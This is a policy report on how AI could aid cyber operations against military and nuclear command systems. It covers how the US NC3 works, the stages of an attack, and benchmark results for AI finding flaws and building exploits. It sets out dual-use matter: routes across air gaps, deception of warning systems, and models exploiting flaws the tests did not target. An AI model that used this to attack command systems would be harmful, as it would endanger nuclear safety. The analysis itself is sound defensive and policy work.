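# AI and cyber operations against military command systems: software vulnerabilities, insider recruitment and nuclear command and control

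## What is a military command system, and what does a cyber operation against one involve?

A military command system is the people, computers, sensors and communication links through which commanders learn what is happening and give orders to their forces. Every armed force has one, with equipment ranging from an infantry battalion's radios to the satellites that serve a head of government. Sensors and units in the field send reports up, staff assemble a picture of the situation, a commander decides, and orders go down. New reports then show whether units carried out the orders. Most of this traffic now passes through software, which has flaws that an outsider can use. A cyber operation against a command system is an attempt to enter or interfere with it through its computers and networks.

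States have run cyber operations against each other for decades, and the difficult ones have depended on small teams of highly trained people. AI systems can now do part of that work, such as searching programs for flaws, and some writers argue that they could also help an intelligence service identify employees it might recruit. The risks are greatest for the systems that control nuclear weapons.

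Much of the public debate about AI and nuclear weapons is about whether a state should let AI into its own launch decision. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, welcomes that agreement and finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command system. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, define AI more broadly and find it already in use in narrow roles, where rule-based programs identify a missile launch from sensor data and pass the result to human operators. An adversary's use of AI to attack the system from outside is a separate problem, because a government could keep all its promises about human control and still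 use AI to attack a rival's networks.

### Nuclear command, control and communications

Specialists call the command system for nuclear weapons NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from an American think tank, describe it as the people, equipment and systems that let the president make nuclear decisions that are informed and that forces can carry out whatever the circumstances. The Pentagon divides the work into five functions:

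- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information on friendly and hostile forces.
- Planning: preparing and revising options for the use of nuclear weapons.
- Decision-making: the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons.
- Force direction: putting a decision into effect, which includes stopping an operation or disabling weapons, and preventing unauthorised use.
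- Force management: the daily business of assigning, training and maintaining the forces.

General Anthony Cotton said that the job of nuclear command and control is to "know when to shoot", to know that the order was authentic, and to "know when to stop" (quoted in Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, 2025). At the time, he headed US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces.

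If missiles were launched at the United States, satellites would detect the heat of their engines within minutes, and ground radars would then track them through the middle of their flight. An intercontinental missile takes less than thirty minutes to reach its target. Before warning staff report an attack to the president, they compare data from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the official name for this, "dual phenomenology". *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) recounts how a training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 each produced a false warning of a Soviet attack and sent nuclear forces to a higher state of alert. The Department of Defense responded with guidance that called for two independent sources.

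The president then confers with advisers and military commanders and decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Only the president can order their use. The time available depends on the crisis and on policy. Shanahan says leaders would have only minutes under launch on warning, a policy of launching after sensors report an incoming attack but before any weapon lands. In other cases, they might deliberate for days or weeks.

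The order then travels to the crews as an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted directive with codes that prove it genuine. It goes out by several routes at once, which Hays says include ground-to-air radio and satellites. An aircraft can reach submerged submarines by trailing a long wire antenna and transmitting at very low frequency. If an attack has destroyed the command posts on the ground, aircrews can send launch commands to the land-based missiles.

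American officials describe their requirements for nuclear command and control as "always/never". The weapons must always fire when the president validly orders it, and they must never fire without such an order, whether through accident, theft or malice. Hays calls the first requirement positive control and the second negative control. The two conflict, since an extra lock makes an unauthorised launch harder but can also fail when a genuine order arrives. Most computer systems don't face this conflict. A bank that suspects an intruder can freeze payments until the morning, but a nuclear command system that shuts down on suspicion fails the "always" requirement because it can't carry out a valid order.

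### The American system and its replacement

The United States built its NC3 in stages, without designing it as a whole. The United States and Canada built a line of radars across the Arctic in the 1950s to detect bombers. Missile-warning radars followed in the early 1960s and warning satellites in the 1970s. The last big round of improvements came in the 1980s. Cortino and Murphy report that people often describe the result as a patchwork.

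The number of parts is uncertain. The May edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gave an estimate of 204 separate ground, space and airborne systems, and by August the Service's figure was 250. The armed forces are unlikely to have fielded 46 new systems in that time, so the total presumably depends on what is counted. Shanahan says that the Air Force alone owns more than 100, and that even the fullest descriptions leave out many ordinary military networks that feed into the nuclear ones.

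The US nuclear command system includes sensors, command posts, communication links, and the forces themselves (bombers, missile submarines and land-based missiles). The main command post is in the Pentagon, Strategic Command has another in Omaha, Nebraska, and two types of aircraft, the E-4B and the E-6B, serve as airborne command posts. The links range from telephone lines and undersea cables to satellites hardened against nuclear effects, and some are commercial. Most of these systems also carry conventional military traffic, an overlap that Saltini and colleagues call entanglement. As a result, an intruder looking for conventional war plans may end up inside equipment that also serves nuclear forces.

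Much of the equipment is old. New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) reported that a system for sending emergency action messages still ran on a type of IBM computer introduced in 1976 and used floppy disks, which the Pentagon planned to replace by the end of 2017. A spokeswoman explained, "In short, it still works." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear C3 Upgrade Tops Modernization Priority List* quotes General John Hyten, a predecessor of Cotton's, telling Congress that the architecture was "robust, resilient, and ancient".

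The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernising NC3 would cost the Pentagon $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, a figure cited by the Congressional Research Service. New infrared satellites will take over missile warning, though the contractor has delayed the first launch to 2026. New communications satellites will succeed the current hardened ones, and the E-4C will replace the E-4B in the mid to late 2030s. Digital equipment will replace analogue equipment, and Cortino and Murphy write that the upgraded communications will rely on internet-like networks. Old and new components will therefore run side by side for a decade or more. Saltini and colleagues point out that the system must keep running without interruption during modernisation.

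### Russia, China and Britain

Far less is public about other countries' systems. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's, like the American one, as a vast Cold War system that links hundreds of ground, space and airborne nodes under a single decision-maker and now needs modernising. They describe China's as much simpler, and say China can adopt current technology quickly because it has little Cold War hardware to retrofit. Their source for China is a 2019 survey, so the description may well understate what China has built since.

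Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so its command system has to reach only one kind of force. The prime minister authorises the use of the weapons, and also writes sealed instructions for the submarine commanders in case an attack destroys the government. Britain also hosts one of the American early-warning radars, at Fylingdales in Yorkshire. The networks and software behind the British system are almost entirely secret, so general statements about how an attack on nuclear command would go are mostly about the United States.

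### The vocabulary of cyber operations

Six terms recur in writing on the subject, and a hotel is enough to explain most of them.

A **vulnerability** is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. For example, one model of hotel room lock might spring open if a guest lifts the handle while turning it. If the manufacturer does not know about the flaw, it is a **zero-day**, and no repair exists yet. The name refers to the number of days the manufacturer has had to work on one. An **exploit** is a working means of using a vulnerability to gain access or cause an effect. For the lock, it would be the exact hand movement that opens the door every time. Someone can know about a vulnerability without having a working exploit for it.

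A **patch** is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, like the updates a phone installs overnight. It protects only those who install it, so attackers still often exploit flaws that stopped being zero-days long ago.

An **air gap** is the separation of a system from the internet and other outside networks. It makes access harder but doesn't rule it out. For example, a laptop that never goes online can still take in files from memory sticks, and a repair shop may still open it. An **insider** is a person who uses their authorised access against the organisation. This can be an employee, such as a night porter with the master key, or a contractor, such as someone from the outside firm that services the locks.

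### The stages of a cyber operation

Accounts of cyber operations divide them in various ways, but most include five stages, and the labour in each is of a different kind.

An attacker begins by learning what equipment the target organisation uses, how the parts connect and who maintains them. This has required people with the right languages and technical background to read large amounts of material, most of it useless. Language models read, translate and sort text quickly, so those who expect AI to change cyber operations expect it to reduce this work. But a model can only read material the attacker has obtained, and states keep most details of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) secret.

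The next step is to find a flaw. Researchers study a program's code, or feed the program malformed input until it crashes and then work out whether an attacker could use the crash. Few people do this well, and finding a single flaw can take months. The search may also find nothing. The boldest claims about AI concern this stage, because a developer can run many copies of a model on the same code at once. The attacker still needs a copy of the software, which anyone can get for a common operating system but which is harder to obtain for a purpose-built military terminal.

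To gain access, the attacker has to turn the flaw into an exploit that works on the real target, whose software version and settings may differ from the test copy's. A failed attempt can alert the defenders and reveal the zero-day, so developers have spent much of their time making exploits reliable. AI is said to speed up the writing and testing. If the target is air-gapped, the exploit also has to be carried across the gap on a piece of equipment, in an update or by a person, and faster programming does not provide a way to do that. The argument about insiders concerns how attackers could get an exploit across.

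To keep access to a network, skilled operators have had to spend months noticing and adapting to what its defenders do. Defenders monitor the network, replace machines and install patches, any of which may expose the intruders or shut them out. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision, might take over much of this routine work. They would do so most easily where the attacker can communicate remotely with the compromised system, which an air gap (separation from outside networks) is meant to prevent.

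To affect a military system, an attacker has to understand what the system does as well as how its computers work. Someone who controls a computer at a radar station still has to know what the data mean and how the crew would react if the display changed. Gaining that knowledge has required engineers, intelligence on procedures and, for the most ambitious operations, rehearsal on copies of the equipment. Claims about what AI can do are weakest for this part of an operation.

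General statements about AI and hacking often do not distinguish between these stages. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the summary of an expert workshop, expects AI to help states and non-state groups hack more efficiently, but does not specify which stages it would help with. The effect of AI on an operation depends on the stage. Suppose an operation takes two years, including six months to find a flaw. An AI system that finds the flaw in an afternoon shortens the operation to eighteen months, a much smaller gain than the speed of the search suggests. But if finding the flaw was the only stage that a less skilled attacker could not complete, the same system lets that attacker carry out the whole operation.

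### Spying, disrupting and deceiving

The requirements of an operation also depend on its aim. A spy reads information without changing it and wants above all to stay unnoticed. An attacker who wants to disrupt the system stops part of it from working, such as by blocking a message route or disabling a warning computer. Deception is subtler because the system seems to work normally while its contents are false. It might show a track for a missile that doesn't exist, omit a real track, or transmit an order that nobody gave.

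These aims affect the always/never requirement differently. Disruption threatens "always" because a valid order may not get through. A false all-clear also threatens "always", by hiding an attack until it is too late to respond. A forged order or a false warning threatens "never". Spying threatens neither directly, but the same access could later be used for sabotage.

Cortino and Murphy warn that AI could disrupt or deceive a command system by interfering with orders or sensor data, causing confusion and slow reactions. They add that a government might mistake AI-enabled cyber harassment of parts of the system for an attack on its forces, and perhaps blame the wrong state. They present this as a possibility and cite no incident. An attacker could cause such a mistake without mastering the system. A forged launch order has to carry the right codes, and a false missile warning has to appear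 in both satellite and radar data, but an unexplained fault in a warning computer during a crisis could alarm a government without passing either check.

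## How good is AI at finding software vulnerabilities?

AI systems now find hundreds of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and its maintainers have confirmed many of them. Nearly all the public evidence concerns programs whose source code, the text that programmers write, was available to the AI system. Customers usually get only the machine instructions produced from it. Many of the largest figures come from companies that sell the models, so it matters who checked each result.

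### Human review and fuzzing

Before language models, people found flaws mainly by reading code or by fuzzing. Code reviewers look for assumptions that an outsider could break, such as that no name is longer than 100 letters. A good reviewer can find almost any kind of flaw this way, but a large program can have millions of lines.

A fuzzer automatically tries huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to find ones that crash a program. Engineers usually add a sanitizer, a tool that monitors the program's memory use and stops it at the first illegal access, so that small errors show up too. Fuzzing is cheap and can run day and night. Google's OSS-Fuzz service applies it to open-source software, whose source code anyone can read.

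Fuzzers don't understand the programs they test. If a program begins by unpacking a compressed file, random changes nearly always produce a file that the program rejects, so the fuzzer rarely reaches the code behind that check. Fuzzers also miss most flaws that don't cause a crash, such as one that lets the wrong person log in.

### What a language-model agent adds

A language-model agent can read a program's code, guess where a flaw might be, write an input to test the guess, run the program and revise the guess based on the result. It can work out from the code what a valid compressed file looks like and build one. It can also notice when code does something different from what the programmer's comments describe, which helps it find flaws that don't cause a crash.

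Testing suspected flaws turned out to be as important as reading the code. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, by the browser's maker, Mozilla, describes early trials in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale. Mozilla writes that agents "completely changed this", because they can test each suspected flaw and drop the ones they can't reproduce.

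### DARPA's two contests

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has held two public contests for machines that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, the machines attacked each other's programs and defended their own. DARPA commissioned these programs for the contest, and they ran on a special operating system. None of the entrants used language models.

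The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source software in two common programming languages, C and Java. It began with 42 teams. DARPA (2024) reported that at the semifinal in August 2024, the teams' systems found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15. They also found one real flaw, in the database program SQLite.

Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *SoK* from the organisers' database, the teams' code and discussions with the finalists. Some of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which also supplied members of the winning team. The teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention, and each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand so that the answers could not have been in any model's training data.

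Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). A year earlier, they had found 37% and repaired 25%. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, of which 11 were repaired, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which 12 were repaired.

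To measure how much of this was due to AI, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same software. It could detect 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. They gave the fuzzer an advantage by aiming it only at the parts of each program that contained a flaw. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and the researchers credit most of that gain to language models. However, in 15 of those 22 cases the organisers had shown the systems a recent code change that contained the flaw, so the systems had much less code to search.

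DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful proof of a flaw, repair, assessment of a bug report, or bundle of these as a task, so $152 is not the cost of finding a flaw. Total spending was $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws, planted and real, in DARPA's count. The per-flaw figure includes the cost of repairs but not two years of the teams' salaries.

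DARPA then offered the finalists further prize money, up to $10,000 per project, to use their systems on important software outside the contest. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects.

### Big Sleep and the OpenSSL findings

Google's DeepMind laboratory and Project Zero, its team of vulnerability researchers, jointly built an agent called Big Sleep. By November 2024 it had found its first real flaw, also in SQLite, and ITPro reported that traditional fuzzing had missed it. In August 2025 Google announced twenty more. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* lists FFmpeg, which processes video, and ImageMagick, which processes images, among the affected programs. *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the agent found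 and reproduced each flaw by itself and that a person then verified it. Google kept the details confidential at first, as is normal for unrepaired flaws, so outsiders couldn't judge how serious the twenty were.

Google Cloud also announced that summer that Big Sleep, together with the company's intelligence on hackers, had identified a critical SQLite flaw that attackers knew about and were about to use. If this is true, an AI agent helped stop an attack before it began. But SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to share any details, so the only evidence is Google's own statement. It's also unclear how much the agent contributed and how much the human analysts had already worked out.

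A result from the security company AISLE is easier to check. OpenSSL is a code library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web, and specialists have studied it for decades. In January 2026 its maintainers published fixes for twelve new vulnerabilities. AISLE says its AI system discovered all twelve, and also 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received a 2025 number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes these figures with approval (Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*). The credit is AISLE's own claim, but the maintainers accepted the flaws as real. The count leaves out any reports that the maintainers rejected, so it can't be used to calculate a false-report rate.

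### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it considered too dangerous to release to everyone. It gave selected companies and open-source developers access so that they could repair their software first. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic write that they hadn't trained the model specifically for security work, and that its ability in this area came with general improvements in programming and reasoning.

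The best-known finding is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The agent found it in a set of a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but the researchers point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several flaws. One of them had gone undetected through 16 years of fuzzing and human review, though the researchers thought an attacker would struggle to exploit it. These sums are for running the model and presumably exclude the time people spent checking its reports.

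Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos Preview with two older Claude models by running each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. The older models each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595. By this measure, it was a little over twice as good at finding flaws, but its lead in turning flaws into working attacks was much larger.

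To check the reports, Anthropic hired security contractors, who reviewed 198 of them by hand and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. But outsiders could examine very few of the flaws in April, because maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of them and Anthropic withheld the rest. Anthropic instead published digital fingerprints of some of its reports. A fingerprint allows the company to prove later that it had a report in April, but not that the report is correct.

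By May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202, a larger sample than in April. Six outside security firms did most of the reviewing and Anthropic did the rest. They found that 9% were false, 28% were real but less serious than the model had rated them, and 62% deserved a high or critical rating. The model therefore overstated the danger much more often than in the April sample.

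By the autumn VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, had questioned Anthropic's latest claim that 91.4% of its findings were true. VulnCheck had reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings five months into the project and counted 202 repaired flaws in 113 software projects. Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates more entries than maintainers had repaired. The ledger doesn't show whether the 91.4% figure is wrong, since a duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else reported first. But the duplicates do mean that there were fewer new discoveries than valid reports.

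In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complains that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. He also says it's "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points can't show whether he is right, because it compared Mythos Preview only with other Anthropic models.

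### What the maintainers report

Maintainers can judge better because they know the code and have to deal with every false report. The two most detailed accounts, from Firefox and a program called curl, seem to contradict each other.

Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview. It later published a breakdown showing that it had rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. This contradicts SecurityWeek's earlier *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, which noted that the official advisory credited only three catalogue entries to Claude and inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor. Those three entries came from earlier work by Anthropic. Mozilla had grouped the 271 under a few shared entries, as it does with everything its own staff find.

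Mozilla rates a flaw as high if ordinary browsing could trigger it, even if nobody has built an attack that uses it. Mozilla says it generally doesn't try to build one. Firefox runs the code of each website in a sealed compartment, so an attacker usually has to exploit several flaws in sequence to take over a computer. Some of the new flaws would help only an attacker who had already taken control of a compartment.

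Mozilla repaired 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Anthropic emphasises that Mozilla found 271 flaws with its newer model, more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in an earlier version of its software with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla attributes the increase both to improved models and to its engineers getting much better at directing them and filtering the results, so the tenfold figure probably overstates the difference between the two models. According to SecurityWeek, Mozilla also says that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the flaws.

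Researchers had previously escaped from Firefox's compartments by tampering with basic objects that the browser's code shares, so Mozilla locked those objects. According to Mozilla's logs, the agents tried this route many times and the lock stopped them.

Curl is a small program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report from someone who had scanned it with Mythos Preview on his behalf. In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability*, Stenberg writes that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. His team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false because they described behaviour already explained in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any mistakes.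 Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing.

Stenberg writes that AI tools in general are significantly better than any traditional code analyser, and that anyone with some time can now find security problems. Over the previous eight to ten months, three other tools (AISLE's system, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security) had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, probably a dozen or more of them for confirmed vulnerabilities. He adds that every AI finding he has seen was a new instance of a familiar kind of error.

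The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Curl is far smaller than a browser, and by May 2026 other AI tools had already removed its easier flaws. Someone outside the project scanned curl once, while Mozilla's engineers had spent months adapting their system to Firefox. Stenberg's experience is good evidence that repeated searches of the same code find fewer and fewer flaws, but weaker evidence about what the model would find in code that nobody has searched with AI.

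The kind of flaw also affects how many reports are false. When a program misuses memory, a sanitizer can confirm the error automatically. All 112 memory flaws that Anthropic reported to Mozilla after tests with Opus 4.6 were real. It is harder to confirm automatically that a program has let in the wrong user or trusted the wrong message, because someone has to know what the program was supposed to do. Curl's report contained no memory flaws, which may explain why three of its five findings were wrong.

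Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), published in July by the Chrome browser's security team, gives the largest total for a single product. Google fixed 1,072 security flaws in two consecutive versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 combined. One flaw found with its Gemini model had been in the code for more than 13 years and could have let an attacker who had already broken into one part of the browser read files on the user's computer. Big Sleep and a second Google tool now check changes to Chrome's code every day, and in May they stopped over 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

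Google checked these results itself. It doesn't break down the 1,072 by severity or method of discovery, and it doesn't give a false-report rate or a cost. Part of the increase came from outside researchers, who had sent in more reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025. Google changed its reward scheme to discourage them from repeating what its own tools had found. It still uses fuzzing, which it says remains especially good at finding flaws that arise from interactions between distant parts of the code.

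### Closed, old and specialised code

Nobody knows how many flaws these systems miss in real software, because there is no complete list to check against. Mozilla has repaired hundreds of flaws and says it hasn't reached the end of them. DARPA's final used 63 planted flaws, so the misses could be counted, and the seven teams together missed nine. Two of the hardest flaws required the systems to carry out encryption or similar calculations, and the language models kept making up wrong results.

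The evidence on closed software, whose owner keeps the source code secret, is thin. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from a program's machine instructions and then search it for flaws. They say they found vulnerabilities this way in closed browsers and operating systems, and in the built-in software of smartphones. None of these vulnerabilities was public in April, so outsiders could not check the claim. Companies have reported many flaws in their own products. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, about 400 of them serious, and its team thought the rate of false reports was lower than for human testers. But Cloudflare has its own source code, while a foreign intelligence service would usually have to steal its target's source code or work without it.

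Old or unusual hardware is a separate problem, because an agent has to run the program to test its guesses. The published tests used software that runs on ordinary computers, most of it written in widely used languages. DARPA's organisers also supplied ready-made tools for building each program and feeding it inputs. Some systems still failed because Wireshark, a program of 4.9 million lines that analyses network traffic, used up their disk space or memory, or because programs with non-standard installation stopped them from starting properly. Zhang and colleagues found that such failures, not the difficulty of the flaws, were the main reason the teams missed flaws that an ordinary fuzzer could find. Software for a discontinued computer or a purpose-built radio would probably cause more trouble, since the agent would need the equipment or an accurate simulation of it.

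On the other hand, obscure software may contain more flaws that are easy to find. OpenBSD, OpenSSL, Firefox and curl are among the most closely examined programs, and years of fuzzing and review had removed most of their simple errors before AI systems searched them. Stenberg expects that any project that hasn't yet used AI tools will find a huge number of flaws when it does. The same could be true of a military program that only its contractor has tested. An attacker who got a copy and ran it might find flaws more quickly than the OpenBSD result suggests.

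## Can AI turn vulnerabilities into working attacks?

AI systems can now build working exploits for some flaws in browsers and operating systems, and in tests they have taken over small simulated company networks from start to finish. Most of these tests left out defences that a real target would have, and success rates fall sharply when researchers switch on standard protections. There is less public evidence from real operations. State hackers use AI for much of their routine work, but in the best-known campaign run mostly by AI, only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

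### From a flaw to an exploit

A report of a software flaw usually includes a proof of concept, an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. This proves that the flaw exists, but an attacker needs to make the program do something specific, such as send back a file or run the attacker's code.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) explains that exploits usually work in stages. A small error might let an attacker change a few bytes of the computer's memory. The attacker uses those bytes to read or change more memory, and eventually to run code. Each stage depends on how the program has arranged its memory at that moment, which is hard to work out from the source code alone.

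Modern systems also have protections meant to interrupt this sequence. Many load a program at a different random address each time, so the attacker can't predict where anything is. Browsers run each website's code in a sealed compartment called a sandbox.

An exploit also has to be reliable, because an attacker may get only one try. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an old flaw in Chrome for which the public exploits worked only some of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, wrote one that worked almost every time. A researcher who helped design the test had once discussed the model's approach with the author of an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex.

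### What the 72.4% figure counted

A 72.4% success rate for Mythos Preview has circulated since April 2026. Feedbagel's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Achieves 72.4% Success Rate in Generating Browser Sandbox Exploits*, for example, repeats the figure, but its headline is wrong because the test had no browser sandbox to escape.

The figure comes from a test on Firefox 147. Carlini and colleagues report that the model built 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Anthropic gives the total number of attempts, 250, in the system card, the safety document it published with the model. The model made five attempts from each of 50 groups of crashes that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found. To succeed, it had to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which a web page's code can't normally do. The test used only Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs this code, without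 the sandbox or the browser's other defences. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version.

The 72.4% is a share of attempts, not of flaws. The model could choose among the crashes, and almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws. Anthropic repeated the test without them. *Firefox 147*, an unofficial summary of the system card's charts, puts full success in that version at 4.4%, although the model still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview could use four different flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably.

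This was still a large advance over Opus 4.6, which had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and picking the most promising flaw out of many is part of an attacker's skill. But the figure is weak evidence of how likely it is that any given flaw can be turned into an attack.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, produced 245 working exploits in 250 attempts on this test, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 87% of its attempts, almost as often as Mythos 5, but produced a working exploit much less often. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it similarly said that the model had become better at identifying flaws but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

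### Tests on a wider range of flaws

ExploitGym is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, made from 898 real flaws that maintainers have since repaired. Ordinary open-source programs account for 520 of them, Chrome's JavaScript engine for 185, and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for 193. University researchers designed the test, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the co-authors. Each model got the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and had two hours to run its own code on the target and retrieve a secret.

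With the main protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, exploited 54, and none of the other four models exploited more than 15. These rates somewhat understate the models' ability, because not every flaw in the set can be exploited. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). On that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited between 25 and 29% of the exploitable flaws. It also made only one attempt at each flaw. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, it was still producing new exploits well after the two-hour mark.

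The models often succeeded in ways that the test didn't count. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 69 further cases by using a different flaw from the one supplied, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Usually the model had found a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases it judged the supplied flaw useless and searched the program for another.

Wang and colleagues then retested each model on the tasks it had completed, this time with standard protections switched on. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120 and GPT-5.4 on 3 of 54. The other models failed on all of theirs. The best model therefore built working exploits against standard protections for about 5% of the 898 flaws.

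That may be enough for an attacker who can try many flaws cheaply. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average, including failures, or roughly $260 for each working exploit with protections off. These figures cover only the cost of the model. The test didn't include Windows or phone software, and the models didn't have specialised tools for writing exploits, which might have raised their scores.

These results came from approved researchers for whom the companies had switched off their safety filters, so ordinary customers don't get the same results. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit. The filters stopped 88% of the attempts before the model took its first action.

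A second benchmark, ExploitBench, kept important protections on. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley chose 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that people had exploited or strongly suspected to be exploitable, and gave the models the code that repairs each one. Mythos Preview took full control of the engine for 21 of the 41, after several attempts at each. No other model did so for any flaw with the same tools. Cheng and colleagues compare this to taking over one browser tab, so the attacker would still have to break out of the tab to reach the rest of the computer. By September, Mythos 5.1 had taken full control in 222 of 410 runs.

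Success is much rarer when the model also has to find the flaw. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model receives a fully patched program and no hint about where to look. Mythos 5.1 caused at least a memory error in 79% of trials, but completely hijacked the program on only 17 of roughly 830 targets, about 2%. The programs come from the OSS-Fuzz collection and have already been closely examined, so other software might be easier to attack.

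Carlini and colleagues report that in one case Mythos Preview combined four flaws into an attack that escaped from both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In another, it took under a day and less than $2,000 to build an exploit that gives an attacker full control of a Linux machine. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. The model sometimes failed, as when it found a serious flaw in software that separates customers on shared cloud computers but couldn't turn it into a working exploit. In April, outsiders couldn't check the browser attacks or most of the flaws.

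The model could also start from a flaw that the maintainers had just patched. The patch shows where the flaw was, but skilled researchers have typically needed days or weeks to build an exploit from it. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview did this without human help, given only the flaw's catalogue number and the patch. Organisations therefore have less time to install a patch before someone can exploit the flaw.

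Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, to check whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, because companies had also started spending far more on looking for them.

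### Attacks on simulated networks

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program or one machine. In most operations the attacker must then find passwords, move to other machines and work out which ones matter. Researchers test these steps on cyber ranges, simulated networks where attacks can do no harm.

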